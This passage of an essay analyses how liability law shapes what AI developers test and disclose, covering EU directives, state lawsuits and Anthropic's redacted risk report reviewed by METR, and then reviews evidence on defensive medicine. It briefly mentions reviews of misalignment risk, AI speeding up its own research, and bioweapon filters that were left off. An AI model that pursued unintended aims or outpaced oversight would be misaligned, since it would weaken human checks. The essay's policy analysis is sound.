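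Ramakrishnan sees value in lawsuits but does not conclude that liability makes companies open overall. The article argues at length that the threat of suits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and calls relying on lawsuits alone "in certain respects perverse". One reason is the worry about proof of knowledge, which the earlier worked example covers. Another is proof of causation. A developer can log how people use a model on its own servers, but not when others run it from published weights, the numbers needed to run the model. If criminals use the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it hard to prove which model the criminals used. The developer therefore has a legal reason to choose the release that is riskier and leaves less evidence. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that the release itself was careless,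 but strict liability does not.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is a bigger problem for AI than for cars or chemicals, where regulators can demand tests even if a company's lawyers advise against them. Society also depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their own systems might do. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose what it already knows about a danger, but not the results of tests nobody ran.

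### Records that prove care

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation makes AI development safer and lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers, so the current secrecy leaves everyone worse off.

Kierans and colleagues begin their legal argument with a 1932 case in which an American court found that a tug's operator had failed to take due care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost because the tug got no weather report. The case shows that a defendant cannot rely on common practice if that practice is unreasonable. Similarly, an AI developer could not excuse skipping a cheap and useful test by showing that its competitors skip it too. Kierans and colleagues conclude that courts may give weight to voluntary standards before any statute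 requires companies to follow them. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

Kierans and colleagues also look at industries that already keep extensive records. They think aviation rules requiring developers to document and trace software throughout its life have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. For nuclear power, they cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that good documentation of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability exposure and make insurance easier to get.

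This evidence is only partly relevant to AI. An aircraft software maker has to keep the records, whereas a chatbot developer can often protect itself by not keeping them. The nuclear research reports the views of people who judge and insure companies, which are useful but not equivalent to verdicts. Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while following its formal procedures, which suggests that a company can produce a lot of paperwork without confronting its most serious risk.

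AI companies do at least use their testing records in their defence. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each one claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and a firm that plans to make this defence needs test results to support it. Ramakrishnan observes that under negligence law a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection. VandeHei and Allen expected chief lawyers to tone down public warnings, but those lawyers could sensibly recommend more testing at the same time.

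OpenAI's scorecard is a protective explanation in that the company relies on it in court. It may also be entirely true. But a firm gains most from publishing the tests its model passed, while outsiders would learn more from the ones it failed. A record helps a defendant most when it shows that the company found a problem and fixed it before anyone was hurt.

Whether it pays to look therefore depends on what courts make of an empty file. In the earlier example, investigating raised the firm's expected cost from $0.6 million to $1.45 million. If a missing record raised the chance of liability from 30% to above 72.5%, investigating would be the cheaper choice, because

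0.02 × 0.725 × $100 million = $1.45 million.

The firm whose files proved that it knew of the danger had only a 60% chance of being held liable. This condition is demanding because, with these numbers, the optimists are right only if a court is more willing to find against a firm that never looked than against one that looked, found the danger and fixed only part of it. A firm that could fix the danger completely would need much less encouragement to look.

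### Why a hospital might ask for an explainable model

Liability can also influence a developer through its customers. Some legal scholars, writing mainly about German and American law, argue that a doctor who uses AI to diagnose patients may need a model that provides explanations to avoid a malpractice suit. The doctor is responsible for noticing when the model is wrong. If it classifies a scan as clear without an explanation, she may not be able to tell whether it missed a tumour or detected something she did not.

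Suppose two models each examine scans from 100 patients with tumours. The opaque model misses five, and the doctors can't tell which. The explainable model misses eight, but doctors who read its reasons catch five of those errors, so only three patients go undiagnosed. The explainable model is then the careful choice, even though it is less accurate on its own. If the doctors caught only two of its eight errors, six patients would go undiagnosed and the opaque model would be better. A court would have to make the same comparison with real numbers. Where two models perform equally well, these scholars think the law requires the explainable one.

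The argument gives developers who want every hospital to need their product a commercial reason to make it explainable. As better methods become available, the standard of care rises, and a doctor who refuses to use a clearly superior tool may eventually be negligent. The scholars think this could happen with an explainable model that fits into a hospital's routine. Using an opaque model might sometimes be lawful, but doctors would generally have no duty to use one.

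This assumes that judges will define careful medicine in this way, though the scholars knew of no court that had decided whether doctors must use such models. It also assumes that the reasons the model displays are the ones that produced its answer. Even if both assumptions hold, the explanation helps the doctor catch a mistake about one patient but need not reveal to her or anyone else how often the product fails.

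### Europe's penalty for withholding evidence

American discovery is unusually broad, and most European countries have nothing like it. The European Union has now given people injured by software a narrower tool. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), states that software is a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

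An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and also require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. If an AI company hands over a mass of raw data, a court could in effect order it to write an explanation.

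If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this. The claimant still has to show that the defect caused the harm, but the court presumes the link if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm. A court can also presume a defect or the causal link when the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove, provided she shows that the defect or the link is likely.

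In the epilepsy example, these rules would let the family use the record of the conversation to make their claim plausible and then ask for the company's tests of medical advice. If the company refused, it would start the rest of the case with a presumption against it. An American federal judge, by contrast, needs proof of intent before telling jurors to presume that a lost electronic file was unfavorable to the party that lost it.

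The presumption applies to evidence that a company has and withholds, so it doesn't directly address tests the company never ran. Another part of the directive makes ignorance less useful. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Because this test is objective, a company gains nothing by showing that it did not know. The directive also provides for compensation but not punitive damages. Without the higher punitive award, the threshold in the worked example falls from 72.5% to 50%.

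The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it does not help a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank turned her down. Evidence that the judge keeps confidential will help the claimant without informing anyone else. No court has yet applied the new rules, because they cover only products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original date of 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Courts will have to decide when an updated version of an older chatbot counts as a new product.

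Member states must also write the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive generally does not bind private companies until a state has put it into national law, so an injured Austrian may have to wait for the new rights.

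The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain from the firms that supply or use them. The Commission withdrew the proposal, which Kierans and colleagues say was abandoned in early 2025. Claims that a firm used AI carelessly therefore still depend on each country's rules.

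### Suits over what a company says about safety

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. According to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026), the states accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that these risks were foreseeable. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately disclose known risks. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product.

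OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and that it was willing to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. No court has decided whether the company's statements were misleading. Such suits can be expensive. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over social media and teenagers.

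The threat of such a suit should discourage a company from publicly calling a product safe when its own tests suggest otherwise. If the engineer's memo reports dangerous medical advice in 4 of 200 conversations and the system card describes the advice as reliable, a state can compare the two documents. The company can avoid this by correcting the system card, but also by writing a vaguer memo or leaving medical advice out of the system card.

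Critics of these suits can therefore reply that firms may learn from them to say less. OpenAI's lawyers have some reason to draw that lesson, because California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack includes an allegation about missed warning signs that is close to what the company had already reported about itself. The state might have discovered the missed signs without OpenAI's 37-page report, but a lawyer at another company might still advise against publishing a similar report on its next incident.

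A company can say less by being vague instead of silent. American courts often dismiss legal claims based on vague praise, which they call puffery, because no reasonable customer would rely on it. A statement that a model passed a particular test is therefore easier to challenge than a statement that the company cares deeply about safety. If judges apply this distinction to AI, suits over safety statements will put the most pressure on precise claims that outsiders can check. A cautious firm may then replace those claims with vague assurances, except where a state transparency law requires the details.

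## The view that other pressures matter more

Plaintiffs' lawyers are a small part of the audience for an AI explanation. Rival developers read it for technical clues, attackers look for weaknesses, and customers and journalists judge the company by it. On this view, these readers and regulators account for most of what firms explain and leave out, and lawsuits make little difference.

Credit scoring supports this view. A bank tells a rejected applicant its reasons because federal rules require it to. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, note that this duty has pushed credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on models that produce clearer reasons. Regulation and liability overlap here, since a lender that breaks the rules may face a penalty or a suit, but the rules set the required contents of the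 rejection letter before anyone complains.

### Two lenders in a market without courts

Mohammadi and colleagues asked how competition alone would affect explanations. In their mathematical model, two lenders use AI to judge applicants. Each lender chooses its explanations first, then the quality of its product, then its price. Quality could mean the accuracy of the AI or how promptly the loan arrives. Providing quality *q* costs a lender *βq*², so each improvement costs more than the last. An applicant gains *θq* from that quality, where *θ* measures how much she cares about it, from 0 to 1. She also pays the price *p* and gains something from the explanation.

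In the model, explanations differ in method and in level, meaning how much they reveal, and lenders pay nothing to provide them. Nobody can sue, steal a trade secret or use an explanation to attack the system, so a lender that explains little does so for commercial reasons.

Price competition can also influence whether a lender explains its decisions. Two lenders with similar products have to compete on price. If only one explains its decisions, applicants who value explanations will pay more for its loans while others choose the cheaper lender, so both lenders can avoid a price war. Mohammadi and colleagues found that this can happen when a regulator sets a level of explanation but lets each firm decide whether to offer it. Without regulation, the lenders' best strategy may be to offer the same level of explanation but use different methods.

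Requiring both lenders to explain everything can leave applicants worse off. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model, shows one way this could happen. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans. If neither explains its decisions, competition pushes the fee down to cost. Now a regulator makes both explain. One lists the factors that counted most, and the other tells applicants what would have changed the decision. Applicants' preferences are spread evenly between the two methods, and *t* is what an applicant at one extreme would lose by getting the other lender's method.

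Each lender can now charge more than cost because some applicants prefer it. A lender that cuts its fee by $1 wins an extra 1/(2*t*) of the market but loses $1 on each applicant in the half it already serves, so it stops cutting once its profit per loan falls to *t*. The value of *t* is small for short explanations, which read much the same under either method, and grows with full explanations, which differ more.

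| | Partial explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an explanation by the ideal method | $40 | $60 |
| Average loss from a less than ideal method (*t*/4) | $4 | $14 |
| Rise in the fee (*t*) | $16 | $56 |
| Average applicant's net gain | $20 | −$10 |

Full explanations are worth more to applicants than partial ones, but the lenders raise fees by more than the added value, which leaves applicants worse off. The lenders profit in this example, but in the model, where they also compete on quality, a full mandate can hurt them too. Mohammadi and colleagues still found that requiring some explanation often makes society better off.

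Given this model, it is risky to infer a legal motive from a firm's silence. If one bank explains its decisions fully and its rival does not, they may be dividing up the market. But the model covers only one kind of explanation. Its applicants already know the quality of each loan, so an explanation cannot warn them of a hidden defect. In the epilepsy example, by contrast, the user's main problem is that she doesn't know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

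The model also omits the reason companies most often give for saying little, that explanations help copycats and attackers. Mohammadi and colleagues left it out partly because they knew of no study documenting that explanations had made such attacks possible. But they were writing in 2022, and about explanations to customers. An internal report on how a company trains its models would be far more useful to a rival than a letter explaining a loan decision.

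### Why a company might keep safety research to itself

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws partly on conversations with staff at AI companies, lists commercial reasons for not publishing safety work. A company may want corporate customers to see it as the only safe supplier. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it would help competitors. A company that expects stricter regulation may withhold methods that would let it comply before its rivals. And if it has found a problem but no solution, publishing would bring bad press. The author thinks duller reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most unpublished safety research.

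The evidence is mostly anecdotal. The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Accounts from OpenAI conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher there, wrote that the company publishes most of its work relevant to extreme risks, while Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. These accounts attribute the pressure to competition and public relations, though staff might not know whether a lawyer had also objected.

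Makers of self-driving cars are a closer parallel because their secrets include accident records. The essay describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the industry about why companies do not share crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One said "the data is the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem reaches the market first. An injured passenger's lawyer would want the same data, so a company that keeps it from rivals also keeps it, for a while, from people who might sue.

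Competition can also lead companies to disclose more. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. He wanted developers to use such figures to set common limits on how fast they advance. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's equivalent figures "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that AI companies rarely share such data. No court or regulator had ordered either disclosure.

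### Anthropic's risk report and the redacted assessment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the most detailed example of a developer withholding evidence for a stated commercial reason. In August 2026 it published a 186-page *Risk Report* that covered, among other topics, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, outsiders may have less and less time to check each one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

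METR, a research organisation, read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

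In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had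 removed confidential details that could help other developers move faster.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Readers must therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that it was under pressure too, because it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

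### Which motives fit the redactions

The redactions fit a motive of commercial secrecy well. A competitor could use estimates of algorithmic progress to decide where to put its own researchers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on these grounds while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusion, including the criticism of the August report. A company that mainly wanted to hide the acceleration would have tried to stop that.

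Anthropic's stated reason also covers a safety motive. A company that believes AI is advancing dangerously fast has grounds to withhold anything that would speed up less careful developers, even if publishing it would not reduce sales.

Reputation and politics might matter too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, and urged Congress to subpoena the company. Detailed forecasts of rapid progress could have strengthened such demands.

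A legal motive is possible but fits less well. If an Anthropic model later caused a disaster, internal forecasts could help a plaintiff argue that the company had foreseen the danger. They would also be easier to use in court than METR's opinion, because they are the company's own statements. But redacting a public report does not keep the underlying records out of discovery. Showing the records to METR would also make little sense for a company worried mainly about plaintiffs, since a court could order METR to produce them.

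Anthropic's treatment of other subjects also suggests that lawsuits were not its main worry. In October METR staff reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such a review could be more useful to an injured person than to a rival. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had much less raw evidence to reveal.

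Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing failure in its August report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company revised its February assessment of that risk for the worse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic had revealed a good deal it "did not have to disclose", assuming it had not left out the worst. A lawyer could have objected to the admission, although there was no known victim who could sue over it.

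Trade secrecy explains the redactions better than it explains the wording of the August report. Competitors would have learned hardly anything more from "roughly twice as fast" than from "not yet twice as fast". Anthropic may have preferred the second phrase because it sounded less alarming or because a lawyer liked it. Anthropic may also have believed the phrase was accurate, since it thought its own estimate was probably too high.

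Weak analysis can also make a report more reassuring than it should be. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that requires no motive. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

### When one secret serves several purposes

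Critics of the third view can reply that a company may have several of these motives at once. In the case of the abandoned check on computing power, a rival would like to know how Anthropic divides its resources, a journalist could write an awkward story about it, and a plaintiff could use a small safety budget as evidence of carelessness. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that, to avoid criticism, a company might keep quiet about a safety method it has developed but considers too expensive to use. A plaintiff could also use that method in court, as happened with the $8.59 fuel-tank change in the trial against GM.

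A claim of trade secrecy can also help a company once someone has sued. A judge may agree to keep a relevant document confidential, although the company usually can't withhold it as it could a privileged one. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so a company that redacts its figures for commercial reasons has a stronger case for confidentiality later. Its lawyers and business managers may agree on every redaction, but for different reasons.

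### How a researcher could separate the motives

One way to estimate liability's effect is to compare what a company publishes before and after someone sues it, using a competitor that nobody has sued as a control. Suppose a developer's system cards give failure rates for 12 of 20 safety tests before a suit and 7 afterwards, while the competitor's go from 12 to 10. The competitor's drop of 2 estimates the effect of market pressure and other shared causes on both companies, which leaves a drop of 3 that might be due to the suit. What the developer stopped reporting would also matter. If the suit concerned medical advice and the developer stopped reporting on medical advice, liability would be a likely cause. If it stopped reporting how much computing power it had used, competition would be more plausible.

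Comparing a company that has been sued with a competitor would not fully isolate the effect of legal risk. A lawsuit also attracts press coverage and regulators' attention, so the company may change its wording to protect its reputation. The competitor's lawyers may also become more cautious after reading about the suit, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Court rulings would help separate legal risk from reputation. If a judge decides that a certain kind of claim cannot succeed, legal risk falls while the bad publicity remains, and companies that had been writing defensively because of that risk should become more open.

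Europe's new liability rules might provide another test, since they raise legal risk without directly changing competition, and member states are adopting them at different times. But the different dates won't help in studying a company that publishes one system card for the whole world, because it will not write a less cautious version for late adopters such as Austria.

The timing of disclosure could also distinguish commercial motives from legal ones. Technical details lose much of their commercial value once rivals have caught up, perhaps within a year or so, but a document can be used against a firm in court for as long as people can still sue. Anthropic would support its stated reason, commercial secrecy, by publishing the redacted measures once they no longer help competitors. That explanation would be much weaker if the company still withheld them after the methods had become common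 knowledge.

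## Whether malpractice risk changes the tests doctors order

American law has reduced or removed the threat of lawsuits for some doctors but not others, which nobody can do for AI companies. Several states have made malpractice suits much harder to win, and some patients in military hospitals could not sue at all. Economists have used both situations to study how doctors behave when the threat is weaker or absent. They measure tests, operations and spending. These are not explanations, but they are far easier to measure than a change of wording.

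Defensive medicine, or care shaped by the fear of a lawsuit, takes two forms. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* distinguishes assurance, investigating low-risk patients more than they need, from avoidance, declining to intervene in high-risk cases. A doctor who orders a brain scan for an ordinary headache to guard against a lawsuit is practising assurance, while a surgeon who turns away a frail patient for the same reason is practising avoidance. Assurance raises spending and avoidance usually lowers it, so their effects can cancel out in a study that looks only at total spending.

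### Why surveys cannot measure its size

Large majorities of doctors say they practise defensively. According to *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, 93% of specialists in high-risk fields in Pennsylvania said so. In a Chicago survey described in *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice*, 92% of medical students and 96% of trainee doctors reported taking extra measures of little clinical value. Only 34% of the students and 43% of the trainees reported avoiding high-risk patients or procedures.

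These figures show how many doctors practise defensively but not how much they do it. Suppose 90% of the doctors in each of two hospitals answer yes, but those in the first each order one unnecessary scan a year and those in the second each order one a day. The survey results would be identical, though the second hospital would be wasting hundreds of times as much money.

Doctors may also misjudge their own motives. Someone who orders a scan for chest pain may fear both being sued and missing a heart attack, and a questionnaire about lawsuits draws attention to the fear of being sued. The profession has campaigned for limits on malpractice suits, which gives its members a reason to stress what the suits cost. But surveys can miss defensive medicine as well as exaggerate it. *Defensive Medicine in an Emergency Department* points out that a test can begin as protection against lawsuits and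 become so routine that doctors forget why they started ordering it.

Rothberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of Defensive Medicine on 3 Hospital Medicine Services*, improved on the usual survey by asking doctors at three Massachusetts hospitals to rate particular orders they had placed. The doctors judged 28% of the orders to be at least partly defensive, and these accounted for about 13% of costs. Wholly defensive orders accounted for only 2.9% of costs. The rest of the 13% was care with mixed motives, and nobody knows how much of it would disappear without the fear of lawsuits. AJMC's *Malpractice Immunity Does Not Prevent Wasteful Spending* reports that the more defensive doctors did not run up higher costs per patient than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal fear drives much of the spending, unless the less defensive doctors were ordering the same things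 out of habit.

### Patients who could not sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used patient records rather than asking doctors about their motives. The records came from the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families, and covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The study concentrated on those who stayed in hospital. Active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice when military doctors treated them on a base. Their relatives could sue over care in the same hospital, and anyone could sue over care in a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

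An example with invented costs per admission shows how the comparison works.

| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active duty | $9,000 (cannot sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | −$1,000 |
| Family member | $9,700 (can sue) | $10,200 (can sue) | −$500 |

In this example, treating active-duty patients costs $1,000 less at military hospitals than at civilian ones. Treating relatives, who can sue in both places, costs $500 less, so immunity cannot explain that half of the difference. The remaining $500, or 5% of the civilian cost, is the estimated effect of losing the right to sue.

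This comparison could still mislead if soldiers with complicated illnesses tended to choose civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of military hospitals, which moved patients for reasons unrelated to their health. Their appendix lists 15 that closed during the period, most under a national programme of base closures. For the average patient who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital, a closure cut the likelihood of inpatient treatment at any military hospital by 23%. Active-duty patients who moved to a civilian hospital gained the right to sue, while their relatives had that right at either kind of hospital. After the closures, active-duty patients' care became more intensive relative to that of their families.

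Both methods showed that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5%. The effect on diagnostic testing, such as X-rays, heart traces and colonoscopies, was much larger. Patients who could not sue had 22% less of it, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper.

Liability therefore seems to have made doctors investigate more, whereas in the earlier example of a $100 million harm it made a firm investigate less. The difference comes from what the plaintiff complains about. Patients often sue because a doctor missed something, and a clear scan is good evidence of care. If the scan shows a tumour, the doctor did not cause it and can treat it. But when a developer finds a fault in its own product, the finding is evidence against the developer.

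Frakes and Gruber found no sign that immunity from lawsuits increased deaths, unplanned returns to hospital or safety incidents, even though patients who could not sue had fewer tests. But fewer than 1 in 200 of the inpatients in the sample died within 90 days, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. According to the NBER summary, the results on outcomes therefore do not settle the matter.

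Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". They inferred a defensive motive because patients who could not sue received less treatment and did no worse. But the right to sue was not randomly assigned, and military hospitals may treat a soldier differently from a soldier's wife for other reasons. An army doctor might send a soldier home early because a clinic on the base can check on him. The NBER summary also cautions that the result may not apply elsewhere. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they may gain less from extra procedures than doctors who charge for each one, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

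The size of the effect also depends on which patients the comparison includes. When Frakes and Gruber limited it to conditions whose treatment patients cannot put off, the estimates ranged from under 2% to about 4%. When they added children and people over 60, the estimates ranged from roughly 4% to 13%. All the estimates are in the same direction, but they vary enough that the 5% figure is only approximate.

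Immunity had the opposite effect in childbirth. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that Frakes and Gruber used the same military rules in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020) and found that immunity increased the number of caesarean sections, with no evidence of an effect on birth outcomes. If the threat of a suit had been making doctors operate unnecessarily, immunity should have reduced caesareans. Doctors who faced liability may have been avoiding surgery that a patient might later blame them for. Obstetric research overall is inconclusive. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings that legal reforms reduced intensive procedures in childbirth, ten that reforms increased them, and 30 that showed no effect.

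### Reforms that made suits harder to win

Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, raised the legal standard for suing over emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence or its equivalent. A plaintiff typically had to show that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead with conscious indifference. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared 3.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, most over 65, in these states and in neighbouring states without such reforms. The study tracked advanced scans (CT and MRI), hospital admissions and charges, because emergency doctors had named scans and admissions as their main defensive practices.

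Only one of the nine results, three for each state, showed a reduction. Charges per visit in Georgia fell by 3.6% (confidence interval 0.9% to 6.2%). Scans and admissions did not fall in any of the three states.

The study was large enough to detect an effect of the size other research suggests. Between a fifth and a quarter of the visits involved a scan, so a 22% cut in scanning, matching the fall in testing among military patients without the right to sue, would have lowered that share by about five percentage points. The data are compatible with a drop of at most 3.3 points in Georgia and about one point in Texas and South Carolina. They fit even less well with a survey in which Massachusetts emergency doctors said 30% of their CT scans were defensive.

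Emergency doctors may not have believed the law protected them. Waxman and colleagues accept that this is partly true, but note that lawyers in the reform states described the new standard as "virtual immunity". Other researchers had found that malpractice claims in Texas fell by 60% and payments by 70% after the 2003 reforms, which covered other specialties too. Waxman and colleagues conclude that doctors "are less motivated by legal risk than they believe themselves to be".

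Many more states have capped damages for pain and suffering. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that earlier reforms of this kind reduced hospital spending on heart patients. In *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, Paik, Black and Hyman (2017) studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. The caps had no significant effect on Medicare hospital spending, but spending under Part B, which mainly pays for doctors' services and outpatient care, rose by roughly 4%.

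Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2019, *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*) followed individual patients and found the same surprising increase in tests. Doctors in states with new damage caps ordered more of the main imaging tests, and spending on laboratory and radiology work rose. Invasive heart procedures such as stents and bypass operations did not increase and probably became less common. The caps had no visible effect on deaths.

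Moghtaderi, Black and Farmer (2016) suggested in a conference paper, *Medical Malpractice Reform and Defensive Medicine*, that caps on damages might increase spending by making doctors more willing to treat risky patients. A cardiologist, for example, may order several scans for a patient she would once have turned away. They also suggested that doctors who worry less about being sued might tolerate more uncertainty about treatment, which could raise or lower the cost of care depending on the case. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

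A cap on damages is also a weak test of whether lawsuits matter to doctors. It limits what a patient can win, but most doctors carry insurance that would have paid anyway. Being sued brings stress, lost time and damage to a doctor's reputation whatever the outcome, and more than 70% of suits against doctors end without any payment to the patient. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid being sued therefore has little reason to change her habits when a legislature caps awards at $250,000.

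Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on such reforms. They concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering awards brought no clear change in diagnostic testing but did reduce other services outside obstetrics, generally without harming patients. They inferred that some of those services had been defensive. Caps therefore appear to change some of what doctors do, but the evidence of an effect is weakest for extra scans, the test doctors mention most often in surveys.

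### Worry and actual legal risk

*Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals*, in I.M. Matters, describes a 2013 study by Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues. The study compared doctors' worries about malpractice with the care they gave Medicare patients who came in with chest pain, headache or lower back pain. The researchers divided the doctors into three groups by their answers to five survey questions about malpractice and defensive practice. The most worried doctors ordered more scans for headache and back pain. For chest pain, they ordered fewer stress tests but sent more patients to the emergency department, which passes the decision, and perhaps the blame, to someone else.

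The researchers then replaced each doctor's worry with measures of the legal risk in the doctor's state, including the number of claims, the size of awards and whether the state capped damages. These measures had no consistent relationship with testing, but worried doctors ordered more tests whether or not state law reduced their risk.

Fear of lawsuits may have caused the extra tests, or a cautious temperament may have caused both the fear and the tests. A doctor who dreads missing a tumour will scan more patients and will probably also report more worry about lawsuits. If temperament is the cause, the extra scans would continue even without the threat of lawsuits. Carrier acknowledged in an interview with Schneider (*Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps*) that doctors order or skip tests for many reasons and that the data left a lot unexplained.

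Other studies find a connection with actual legal risk. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, which covers 2008 to 2017, found that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. But claims and admissions both fell over that decade, so part of the association may come from declines that had separate causes.

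Defensive spending may also reduce malpractice claims, in which case the worry is reasonable. In the BMJ, Jena and colleagues (2015) compared what doctors in Florida hospitals spent per admission with the claims against them in the following year. In most specialties, those who spent more faced fewer claims. Among internists, the annual chance of an alleged malpractice incident was 1.5% in the lowest-spending fifth and 0.3% in the highest. The study could not establish why the doctors had spent the money. Extra care may have prevented injuries, which would make it good medicine, or, for reasons not in the records, the high spenders' patients may have been less likely to sue.

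### How large the effect is

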